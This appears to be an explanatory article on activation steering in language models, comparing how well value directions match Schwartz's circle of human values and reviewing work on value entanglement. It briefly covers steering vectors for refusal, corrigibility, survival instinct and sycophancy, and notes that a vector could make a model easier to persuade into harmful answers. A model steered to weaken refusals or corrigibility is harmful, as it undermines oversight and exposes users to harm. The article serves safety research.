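# Value geometry in language models, and how to validate activation steering as a safety intervention

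## Activation steering and Schwartz's theory of human values

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in stages until it can predict the next piece of text. To steer the model, a researcher adds another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations partway through. This does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training.

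Researchers first built steering vectors for fairly simple targets such as sentiment and topic, then for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and most recently for human values such as benevolence and tradition. Values are a harder case because they seem to form a system. People who prize obedience usually care less about independence, and if a language model has learned the same pattern from human text, steering it towards one value should also change others. People who want to use steering to make models safer have good reason to find out whether this happens and whether they can predict which values will change.

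Steering appeals to safety researchers mostly for practical reasons. The standard way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which changes its weights through further training. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter chat model on 1,000 examples took them ten minutes on two. The saving is modest at this size, but making the vector requires no training, so it also needs less memory. Steering is also easy to undo, because the model behaves as it did before once the vector is no longer added. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) point out that leaving the weights alone may avoid the loss of old abilities that fine-tuning can cause, and that a vector,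 unlike a written instruction, takes up no room in the prompt. Most of their paper, however, is about where steering fails.

### Directions inside a model

The models discussed here are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token, a word or part of a word, has its own vector. Each layer in turn computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into probabilities for the next token. In GPT-2-XL, which early steering experiments used, each token's vector has 1,600 numbers.

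A vector of 1,600 numbers is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, and it can be moved in different directions in that space. Most steering work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode high-level concepts approximately as directions. Under this hypothesis, moving the activation along a concept's direction makes the output show more of that concept, and moving it the opposite way makes the output show less. A value direction is the direction associated with one value, and a model's value geometry is the pattern of similarities and oppositions among its value directions.

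The usual measure of similarity between two directions is their cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (2, 2) have a cosine similarity of about 0.89.

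Researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation to compare a table of such similarities with a theory's predictions. It replaces each number with its rank and measures how well the two rankings agree, again on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a theory predicts similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.8 for three pairs of values, and a model gives 0.30, 0.28 and 0.05. The rank correlation is 1, even though the pair predicted to conflict sharply has a slightly positive similarity. A high rank correlation therefore shows that the similarities are close to the predicted order, but not that opposing values have negative similarities.

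One neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and a direction taken straight from the activations may also mix concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, so that they can build a steering vector from only the relevant features. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) includes a method of this kind in its comparison of value directions.

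Results differ between base models and instruction-tuned models. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further, often with human ratings of its answers, to follow requests and behave like an assistant. This extra training alters the model's internal directions without replacing them. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors built from the base version of Llama 2 still steered the chat version, most strongly between layers 10 and 15.

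### Early steering work

Researchers steered image models before language models, for example by shifting activations along a direction that corresponds to smiling. By 2022, others were using gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn, to search for vectors that made a language model produce chosen sentences. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a vector without this search. They ran the model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the difference while the model continued a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with compliments. A vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2-XL completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90% when added at the best layer.

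*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) addressed safety more directly. It proposed studying models through their internal representations of high-level concepts, by first locating a concept and then changing it, and applied this method to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Increasing honesty this way raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the unaided model.

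A vector computed from a single pair of words also picks up incidental differences between those words. Panickssery and colleagues (often cited as Rimsky et al., after the lead author's other surname) averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. They tested seven alignment-relevant behaviours, including corrigibility (accepting correction or change by humans), survival instinct and refusal. Their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), has become the common reference point. It is contrast-based, meaning that it derives the direction from differences between activations on contrasting examples. Output-optimised methods continue the older practice of searching for a vector, fitting it so that the model produces the wanted answers.

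### How CAA works

The raw material is a set of multiple-choice questions. One of them tells the model that its developers want it to use more slang and asks for its consent, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The researcher feeds in the question twice, once with each letter at the end, and records the residual stream at the position of the letter, at one chosen layer. Since the two prompts differ only in that letter, most of what they share cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other. Averaging over the whole set gives the steering vector, and steering then adds a multiple of it:

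$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right), \qquad a' = a + \alpha v$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ is the activation for the answer to question $i$ that shows the trait, $a_i^{-}$ is the activation for the answer that does not, $N$ is the number of questions, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ steers the model away from the trait. Tan and colleagues shuffle which letter marks the answer that shows the trait, because otherwise the vector might capture little more than the difference between "A" and "B".

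Shrink the stream to two numbers and the arithmetic fits on one line. Say three questions give the contrast differences (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 0). Their average is (3, 1). That vector has length √10, about 3.16, so the unit vector along it is roughly (0.949, 0.316). If the current activation is (1, 4) and the strength is 2, the steered activation is

$$(1,4) + 2\,(0.949,\,0.316) \approx (2.90,\,4.63)$$

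Without the rescaling to unit length, the same strength would have moved the activation farther, to (7, 6). Strengths from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each team scaled its vectors.

The example also shows that CAA does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) emphasises. Measured along the steering direction, (1, 4) moves from about 2.2 to 4.2. An activation of (7, 2) moves by the same amount, from about 7.3 to 9.3, although it may have needed no steering. The strength sets the size of the shift, but the activation's final position also depends on the prompt.

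Activation steering also requires choosing a layer. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer at strengths of 1 and −1 and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They then varied the strength at the best layer only, and kept it modest because larger values made the model's writing visibly worse.

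### Two ways of scoring a steered model

In a forced-choice test, the model chooses between two answers to a question, one of which shows the trait, and researchers measure how far steering shifts it towards that answer. Some teams count how often the model picks the answer that shows the trait. Panickssery and colleagues average the probability that the model gives that answer, and Tan and colleagues use the difference between the raw scores of the two answer letters, before the model turns them into probabilities. On 50 held-out corrigibility questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength −1.

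The alternative is to let the model write freely and have a judge, usually another language model, rate how strongly the text shows the trait. This is closer to how people use these systems, but messier. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the text out of ten. They warn that its scores can shift with the wording of the scoring prompt and may carry biases that human raters lack. They checked a sample by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4's scores.

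The two formats can give different results. Steering for refusal raised the forced-choice probability in the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.56 at strength −1 to 0.86 at strength 1, but the judged refusal score for the 7-billion-parameter model's free text barely changed, from 4.60 to 4.62. The difference in model size confounds this comparison, but the results are still reason enough not to substitute one kind of score for the other.

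Either format will measure the target effect, which is the change in the behaviour the vector was built to change. It will also measure spillover, which is the change in anything else, if the test includes questions about more than the target behaviour.

### Schwartz's circle

Predicting spillovers among values requires a theory of how values relate. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz published the most influential one in 1992. He defines basic values as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance from person to person, and guide people's lives. The idea of arranging values in a circle goes back to his earlier work with Wolfgang Bilsky. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* recounts that they reanalysed an older questionnaire and found that values closer together on a circle correlate more positively.

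Two values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle when a person can pursue both in a single decision. Defying authority serves both self-direction and stimulation, so these sit side by side, but it violates conformity, so conformity sits across the circle. Schwartz compares the arrangement to a colour circle, where shades blend into one another and the boundaries between them are partly a matter of convenience. The circle has four broad regions, called higher-order values, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) regards conflicts between particular values, such as power and universalism or tradition and hedonism, as close to universal.

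The original list had ten values. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same circle into 19 narrower values in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*. The table follows the grouping in *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*.

| Higher-order value | Values in the refined list | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thought, action), stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
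| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power (dominance, resources), face | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security (personal, societal), tradition, conformity (rules, interpersonal), humility | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (dependability, caring), universalism (concern, nature, tolerance) | Self-enhancement |

Face here means protecting one's public image. Face, hedonism and humility each lie on a border between groups, so one could reasonably place any of them in the neighboring group.

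Research on language models mostly uses a version with 20 categories. It adds "Universalism: Objectivity", the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view of the world, between tolerance and self-direction of thought. If the 20 values are equally spaced, neighboring values are 18 degrees apart, which makes the circle easy to turn into numbers. However, Schwartz and colleagues caution that the distances may be unequal and that values drawn opposite each other do not necessarily conflict most strongly.

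People's answers reproduce the circle only approximately. In the 2012 study, 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries read short descriptions of people with particular goals and rated how similar they were to each person. The researchers mapped the items using multidimensional scaling, which places items close together if their ratings rise and fall together. The four higher-order values appeared in every sample, and in 80% of the samples at least 17 of the 19 values had their own region. But benevolence and universalism were swapped relative to the theory's circle in all 15 samples, with a partial exception in three.

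Studies of other groups give similar results. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, could measure all 19 values and the four broad ones among 9,590 people. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* found 12 of the 19 values where the theory places them, with others displaced or merged. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, the map "generally replicated" the structure but did not separate conformity from tradition, although it also had to fit six values from a rival questionnaire. The broad regions look more reliable than the exact order of values within them, so a model that matched the ideal circle perfectly would fit the theory more closely than people's responses do.

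Schwartz's circle of human values summarises how ratings vary across thousands of people, while a model's value geometry consists of angles between vectors inside one network. A resemblance between the two would be an interesting finding, but it is not guaranteed.

Psychologists use Schwartz's theory more than any other value theory in cross-cultural research. The scoping review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* counted 34 articles that used it and ten that used Moral Foundations Theory. In its revised form, Moral Foundations Theory sorts moral concerns into six foundations, two that centre on individuals (care and equality) and four that bind groups together (proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity). It allows a much coarser test than Schwartz's theory because this division is its only structure, with no circle or opposing pairs.

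### The argument for trusting steering

Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that if steering vectors capture real relationships among values, then steering one value should strengthen related values and suppress conflicting ones. They also suggest that this matters for reliable alignment. Their reasoning has four premises when stated as an argument for relying on steering.

1. Models hold value directions: for each value there is a direction along which the model expresses more of it.
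2. These directions form much the same pattern as human values do.
3. The pattern predicts what steering will do, to the steered value and to the others.
4. If people can predict what steering will do, they can rely on it.

A vector's success on forced-choice questions does not establish premise 1, because the vector may encode a shortcut, such as a tone of voice that happens to accompany the right answers in the dataset.

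Premise 2 concerns geometric fidelity, which is how closely a model's value geometry matches the pattern Schwartz's theory predicts. Abootorabi and colleagues report a moderate match for contrast-based methods and almost none for output-optimised ones.

Premise 2 could hold without premise 3, and vice versa. If a model's directions for tradition and hedonism lie close together, steering towards tradition might also raise hedonism. The angle between the directions would predict this, while Schwartz's theory would predict the reverse, so the geometry would be useful for predicting the effects of steering even though it doesn't resemble the structure of human values. In another model, the directions might form a clear circle that later layers don't use, so steering would have effects that the circle doesn't predict.

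Premise 4 looks the weakest, since a change can be predicted and still be harmful. The circle also covers only values, and refusing dangerous requests is not one of its 20 categories. A vector could therefore shift all 20 as the theory predicts and still make the model easier to persuade to give harmful answers.

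## How closely a model's value directions follow the human pattern

Language models can reproduce Schwartz's circle in their written answers. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), researchers instructed models to hold particular values, gave them a questionnaire from Schwartz's research and mapped the correlations among the answers. The circle appeared for every model they tested. But a model trained on a lot of text about people could give such answers without arranging its activations in a similar way, and steering changes the activations.

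Abootorabi and colleagues used seven steering methods to build a direction for each of the 20 values, measured the angles between the directions, and compared those angles with the ones on the circle.

### The texts behind the directions

Their dataset has 26,428 items, each with a question, a value, an answer that expresses the value and an answer meant to be neutral about it. Psychological questionnaires supplied 911 items. The other 96.6% came from arguments in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023), collected to train software that detects values in text. Some of these arguments come from newspaper editorials, religious writing and an online forum on the future of Europe, but most are short statements by crowdworkers on controversial topics. Three annotators labelled each argument for 54 narrow values,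 which the Touché23 dataset groups into the 20 categories.

Abootorabi and colleagues built contrasting pairs from arguments labelled with the values they express. For example, an argument labelled "Security: societal" and "Universalism: concern" defends economic sanctions because they provide security and ensure fair treatment. The team rewrote each argument's conclusion as a question and kept the human-written reason as the positive answer. A language model then wrote the negative answer using one of six strategies, such as disputing the facts, objecting to the cost or citing a case where the policy backfired. The negative answers were meant to be value-neutral, but they are mostly rebuttals, so their content is less neutral than intended. The team checked 100 generated answers by hand and accepted 89. Most of the rejected ones still expressed the value or differed too little from the positive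 answer.

For each value, the team sampled 200 pairs, used 90% to build the direction and kept the rest for testing.

### From steering methods to comparable vectors

Four of the seven methods are contrast-based:

- CAA averages the activation differences between positive and negative answers.
- Sparse activation steering (SAS) takes a similar difference among the features of a sparse autoencoder.
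- SphericalSteer rotates the activation towards CAA's direction without changing its length.
- ODESteer trains a classifier to separate the two kinds of answer, then moves the activation in small steps towards the positive side.

The other three are output-optimised:

- OPT uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes the positive answers more likely and the negative ones less likely.
- BiPO fits a vector that favours the preferred answer when added and the other answer when subtracted.
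- COLD-Steer estimates how the activations would change if the model took one small training step on the wanted answers.

A rotation has no steering vector to compare with CAA's, so the team recorded the average change that each method made to the activations, which they call the effective shift:

$$v_b = \mathbb{E}_x\left[a^{\text{steered}}(x) - a^{\text{original}}(x)\right]$$

Here $b$ is the value and $x$ runs over a set of prompts. If a method adds a fixed vector, the shift is that vector scaled by the strength used. For SphericalSteer and ODESteer, the shift leaves out how the movement varies between prompts, which probably puts them at a slight disadvantage.

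All 20 vectors also share a component, because every positive answer argues for something and nearly every negative answer argues against it. To remove this component, the team subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each one. This is called mean-centring, and it can change cosine similarities a lot. For example, the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.92. Their average is (5, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1.

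The example exaggerates the effect of centring, because two centred vectors always point in opposite directions. With 20 vectors of equal length, centring only requires the average similarity between different values to be −1/19, or about −0.05. Even so, a negative similarity after centring means only that two values lie on opposite sides of the average. The uncentred vectors, which researchers add when they steer a model, may still point in much the same direction.

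### Scoring the match

The cosine similarities between the centred vectors form a 20-by-20 table. The theory needs a table of its own, which Abootorabi and colleagues made by spacing the values evenly around the circle and taking the cosine of the angle between each pair:

$$T_{bb'} = \cos(18^\circ \times k_{bb'})$$

where $k_{bb'}$ is the number of steps between the two values by the shorter route. Neighbours such as "Benevolence: caring" and "Universalism: concern" get 0.95. Values five steps apart, such as self-direction of thought and power through dominance, get 0. Self-direction of thought and tradition are ten steps apart and get −1.

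The main score is Spearman's rank correlation between the two tables over the 190 pairs of values. An ordinary linear correlation gave almost the same result.

The hierarchy correlation uses the groups on the circle and ignores the exact angles. It gives each pair of values a distance of 1 if they belong to the same narrow family, 2 if they share only a higher-order value, 5 if they have no clear relation and 10 if they belong to opposing groups. It then measures whether similarity falls as this distance rises. Since this is also a rank correlation, only the order of the four numbers matters.

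Unlike the two correlations, the polarity score depends on how large the differences are. It is the average similarity of pairs within a family minus the average similarity of pairs from opposing groups.

### Results for the seven methods

The fullest comparison used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B. The "raw activations" row is a baseline without steering that uses the model's average activation on the positive answers, without subtracting anything for the negative ones.

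| Method | Type | Rank correlation, base | Hierarchy correlation, base | Polarity score, base | Rank correlation, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Contrast-based | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| CAA | Contrast-based | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | Contrast-based | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | Contrast-based | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Raw activations | Baseline | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
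| BiPO | Output-optimised | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| OPT | Output-optimised | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | Output-optimised | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.06 |

None of the output-optimised methods has a statistically significant correlation with the circle. SAS matches the circle best, but only loosely. Its linear correlation is also 0.51, so the theory accounts for about a quarter of the variation in its similarities.

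ODESteer does little better than the raw activations, so the evidence for contrast-based methods comes mainly from the top three, CAA, SphericalSteer and SAS. Their results are not independent, because SphericalSteer uses CAA's direction and SAS applies much the same subtraction to different features.

### Why a vector fitted to outputs can ignore the model's own pattern

Output-optimised methods still worked on their targets on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, despite the poor match. OPT raised the rate at which the model chose the value-aligned answer by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for CAA and 9.4 for SphericalSteer. The output-optimised methods did worse by comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, where they gained between 6.0 and 7.5 points while CAA gained 17.6 and SAS 19.9.

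A vector can change a model's answer without following the model's representation of a value. Suppose, for example, that an activation has two numbers, and the later layers add them to determine how strongly the model favours the value-aligned answer. Texts about benevolence raise the first number by 2, and texts about tradition raise the second by 2. Averaging contrast differences gives (2, 0) for benevolence and (0, 2) for tradition, so the two directions are at right angles, as they are in the model.

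An output-optimised method only needs to raise the sum by 2. The vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all do this, but gradient descent starting from zero would find (1, 1) for both values, because that direction raises the sum fastest. The fitted vectors would then reflect what the later layers respond to and contain no information about how benevolence and tradition are related.

Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that these methods learn shortcuts, which may be true but can't be established from the angles alone. A fitted vector might act on a mechanism the model uses to choose answers, even if that mechanism is not arranged like Schwartz's circle. The fitting could also be unstable, because a few hundred examples only very loosely determine a vector with thousands of numbers. Two runs for the same value might therefore give quite different vectors. Fitting each value several times and comparing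 the vectors would help separate these explanations.

### Larger models and instruction tuning

Within each model family, geometric fidelity rises with model size for CAA and SphericalSteer, while the raw activations show no steady trend. The rank correlation for CAA rises from 0.25 in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to 0.34, 0.41 and 0.46 in the 2-, 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions. In Google's Gemma-3 family, it rises from 0.13 at 1 billion parameters to 0.41 at 12 billion.

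Scores depend on more than model size. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scores 0.33, about the same as the much smaller but newer Qwen3.5-2B. Gemma-4-31B is stronger than Qwen3.5-4B on general tasks but scores slightly lower, at 0.38. The polarity score also changes less regularly with size than the rank correlation does, falling from 0.30 to 0.27 between the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models.

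Comparisons between families need extra caution because the paper gives two different results for CAA on Llama-3.1-8B. The rank correlation is 0.37 in the comparison of models and 0.50 in the comparison of methods, and the paper does not explain the difference. The lower figure puts Llama 0.09 behind Qwen3.5-9B, which fits the claim that newer families have more faithful value geometry, but the higher figure puts Llama ahead.

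Instruction tuning, unlike greater size, lowers the rank correlation with the human pattern. On Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation falls from 0.46 to 0.24 for CAA and from 0.51 to 0.33 for SAS. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so the lower figures are more relevant to safety. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the cause of the drop is unclear. Instruction tuning may rearrange a model's value directions. It may also change how the model processes arguments that other people wrote, which would alter the measurement even if the model still expressed its own values in the same way.

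### A check with Moral Foundations Theory

The team repeated the comparison with the six moral foundations, using 200 items for each. They started from Reddit comments that at least three trained annotators had all assigned to the same single foundation. The score is the average similarity within the theory's two groups minus the average similarity between them.

On both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, CAA, SAS and SphericalSteer scored between 0.09 and 0.10. The raw activations scored below 0.002, and the output-optimised methods ranged from −0.03 to 0.03. ODESteer was again the weakest contrast-based method, and its score on Llama (0.038) was not far above OPT's (0.027). The gap between contrast-based and output-optimised methods therefore doesn't depend entirely on Schwartz's circle.

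### 190 similarities from 20 vectors

The reported p-value for CAA on Qwen3.5-9B-Base is 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹, which means a correlation this strong would occur by chance about once in 43 billion attempts if the 190 similarities were independent. They are not independent, because they come from only 20 vectors and each vector contributes to 19 of them. If an unlucky sample of texts distorted the hedonism vector, 19 similarities would shift together.

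A permutation test takes this into account. It keeps the measured similarities fixed and shuffles the names of the 20 values. For example, the hedonism vector might be relabeled as tradition while keeping its similarities to the other 19 vectors. The researcher recalculates the rank correlation after each of thousands of shuffles. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which the shuffled names match the theory at least as well as the real ones.

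The paper does not include such a test, but a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose the 20 directions formed a perfect circle in an order unrelated to Schwartz's. Shuffling the names would then produce a correlation of 0.46 or more about once in 2,000 attempts. Real directions don't form a perfect circle, so the true figure would be different, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near one in billions. The main CAA result would probably survive the test. The correlation of 0.24 after instruction tuning is much less secure, since the same calculation gives about 1 in 60. Abootorabi and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers could run the test.

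Shuffling the foundation names in the Moral Foundations check cannot give a p-value below 1/15, or about 0.07, even if the theory's grouping scores highest, because there are only 15 ways to choose two foundations out of six.

### Texts that express several values

A permutation test can show that the match is unlikely to be luck, but not where it comes from. It could come from the labelling. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report that 89% of their arguments carry more than two value categories. An argument can appear under each of its values, which is how 9,324 arguments became about 25,500 items. If two values shared 60 of their 200 positive answers, 30% of the texts behind each direction would be the same, and that overlap alone would make the directions look similar.

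Shared texts would inflate the match with Schwartz's circle if neighbouring values shared the most. Neighbouring values do sometimes share texts, but so do distant ones. The argument about sanctions combines societal security with universal concern, which are seven steps apart. Another, about state powers during epidemics, combines universal concern with power through dominance, which are nine steps apart. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), a study of software that detects values in text, found that using Schwartz's ordering made the software's predictions more consistent with his theory, while using the observed pattern of shared labels barely helped.

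Abootorabi and colleagues tested the problem directly by choosing texts with a single label wherever they could, but some values had too few, so only about half of the new sample had one label. On Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the rank correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA and from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS. On Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.50 to 0.43 for CAA. All four contrast-based methods still had much higher correlations than the output-optimised ones.

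The team point out that the raw activations' score also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12 on Qwen, and attribute part of the decline to the different mix of texts. But the raw activations come from the same positive answers, so shared labels could have inflated their score too, and either explanation fits its decline. Some of the original match may therefore have come from shared texts. Because half the sample was multi-label, we can't tell how much of the match would remain without them.

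Even a text with a single value label may express more than one value. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), pairs of people each chose the most prominent of ten Schwartz values in the same short Russian text, and they agreed only 62.4% of the time.

### Human answers and machine answers

People wrote most of the positive answers and a model wrote the negative ones, so a contrast between them might capture the difference between human and machine prose. It might also capture a difference in length, since the generated answers averaged 26.8 tokens and the human ones 22.2. Centring removes only the part of these differences that is the same for all 20 values. Some would remain if, for example, people wrote about religion in a more distinctive style than about taxes.

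Paraphrasing is a better test of whether writing style explains the match. The team had a model rewrite every question and both answers, so that all the wording came from the same source, and then rebuilt the vectors. The rank correlation for CAA barely changed, at 0.46 on Qwen and 0.49 on Llama, so human wording is unlikely to be the main source of the match.

Paraphrasing keeps the subject of each argument, though, and the subject may matter more than the style. In the dataset of Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, 7,368 of the 9,324 arguments concern 71 topics. Two values may have similar directions because people invoke both when arguing about the same few policies. Comparing values within a single topic would control for this.

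The team also reports drawing a new sample of 200 pairs for each value, with no overlap with the original. CAA then scored 0.44 on Qwen and 0.53 on Llama. This makes it unlikely that the original result came from a lucky choice of examples, but any bias in the full dataset would affect both samples. The dataset also has only 296 items for hedonism and 336 for interpersonal conformity, too few for two separate samples of 200.

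The same texts give a correlation with the human pattern of 0.13 for a small Gemma-3 model and 0.41 for a larger one, which is some evidence that the match is not purely an artefact of the dataset. The larger model might represent values in a more human way, or it might just pick up more of the topics and labels that the texts share.

### Directions built from a model's own answers

In an independent study, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) collected answers from instruction-tuned models, mainly to questions that real users had asked chatbots. Another model judged whether each answer expressed one of Schwartz's ten original values. The researchers averaged the activations for answers that did and subtracted the average for answers that did not. Because models wrote all the answers, this method avoids the contrast between human and machine writing.

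One set of value directions came from the model's ordinary answers, and another came from answers it gave after an instruction to prioritise the value. The two directions for each value were then used to find the axis they had in common. In a two-dimensional plot of the ten shared axes for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the values clustered in line with Schwartz's four broad groups. Fitting this map to the theoretical circle gave an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four groups, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The axes that captured the differences between the two sets did not form a circle.

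Four groups are easy to fit to a circle, so the result for the ten individual values is more informative. Together, the ten matched the theory significantly better than random baselines, a more suitable comparison than a test that assumes independent pairs. Since the models were instruction-tuned, the study also suggests that instruction tuning weakens the human pattern without erasing it. The study does not solve the problem of overlapping values, because a single answer can express both benevolence and universalism and so contribute to both directions.

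## Where a model's value structure departs from the human one

A model can match Schwartz's circle fairly well and still link its values to things that people keep separate from them. The circle compares values only with one another, so we can't use it to detect when a model's sense of right and wrong also affects its judgement of grammar or prices. We also can't tell from the angles between directions which value influences another, or whether a direction that registers a value has much effect on the model's decisions.

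### Moral judgements that leak into grammar and price

People call a kind act, a well-formed sentence and an expensive watch "good" without confusing the three. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models also keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart. It found that many don't, and it calls this confusion value entanglement.

The team built a contrast-based vector for each kind of value. The moral vector came from 48 sentences about admirable actions, such as smuggling clean water into a war-torn city, and 48 about terrible ones. The grammar vector came from correct and incorrect sentences, and the economic vector from expensive and cheap objects, such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg. They then tested the vectors on new material. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the economic vector's scores for new objects correlated at 0.77 with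 the objects' real prices. None of the vectors tracked unrelated qualities such as the size of animals.

The main test used 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral. Each action appeared in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so morality and grammar varied independently across the 68 sentences. A second set kept the grammar correct and mentioned an irrelevant object. In one sentence the narrator donates a kidney and notices a $25 Casio on the nurse's wrist, and in another the watch is a $7,500 Omega. People judged morality and grammar separately in the first set, and their ratings of the two had a correlation of only 0.05.

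The team scored each sentence by taking the dot product of its activation and each vector, which is called a projection. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the moral and grammatical projections had a correlation of 0.75. Moral projections depended on the action and not on the grammatical errors, but grammatical projections depended on both, so the distortion ran only from morality to grammar.

In the same model, the correlation between moral and economic projections reversed sign, from 0.37 at layer 9 to −0.80 at layer 17. Two other models showed a similar reversal. The measured relationship between two values in a model can therefore depend heavily on the layer.

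Projections onto two vectors can also be correlated when the vectors' cosine similarity is zero. For example, a moral direction (1, 0) and a grammar direction (0, 1) are at right angles, but four sentences with activations (2, 2), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−2, −2) would have perfectly correlated moral and grammatical projections. Adding the moral vector would still leave the grammatical projection unchanged at that layer. The 0.75 correlation shows that sentences with higher moral projections tended to have higher grammatical projections, but it doesn't show that the two vectors point the same way.

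### Which models show the confusion in their answers

The team also asked models to rate the sentences from −10 to +10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which has no grammatical errors. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water.

The table shows how closely some models' ratings followed the quality they were meant to measure, and how closely they followed the morality of the action.

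| Model | Grammar ratings: with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: with morality | Price ratings: with real price | Price ratings: with morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
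| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

Confusion about grammar appeared mostly in open-weight models. Confusion about price was more widespread and also affected small closed models, though Cho and colleagues did not see entangled behaviour in the large closed ones. Among the models tested, parameter count was almost unrelated to the degree of entanglement. Models from the same family tended to be similar, so the training recipe is a more likely influence than size.

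Immoral and ungrammatical sentences may both be rare in training text, but this explains little of the correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's moral and grammar ratings. When the team chose versions of the sentences that Qwen2.5-7B predicted about equally well at each level of grammar, the correlation was still 0.40, compared with 0.46 originally. A more serious limitation is that all 68 sentences describe the same 17 actions, so a few actions with peculiar wording could have a large effect on the results.

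### Reversing the moral direction

The correlations alone don't show that moral information interferes with the other ratings. To test this, the team changed the activations while the model was rating sentences:

$$x' = x - 2\,(x \cdot \hat m)\,\hat m$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat m$ is the moral vector scaled to length 1. Subtracting the component of $x$ along $\hat m$ twice reverses that component, while subtracting it once would remove it. The team used reversal because removal gave unreliable results.

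In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the reversal lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human norms from 0.92 to 0.68. Its grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and at the best layer, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B gave consistent results, and ratings of unrelated qualities showed no consistent change. This is causal evidence that moral information was interfering with judgements of grammar and price.

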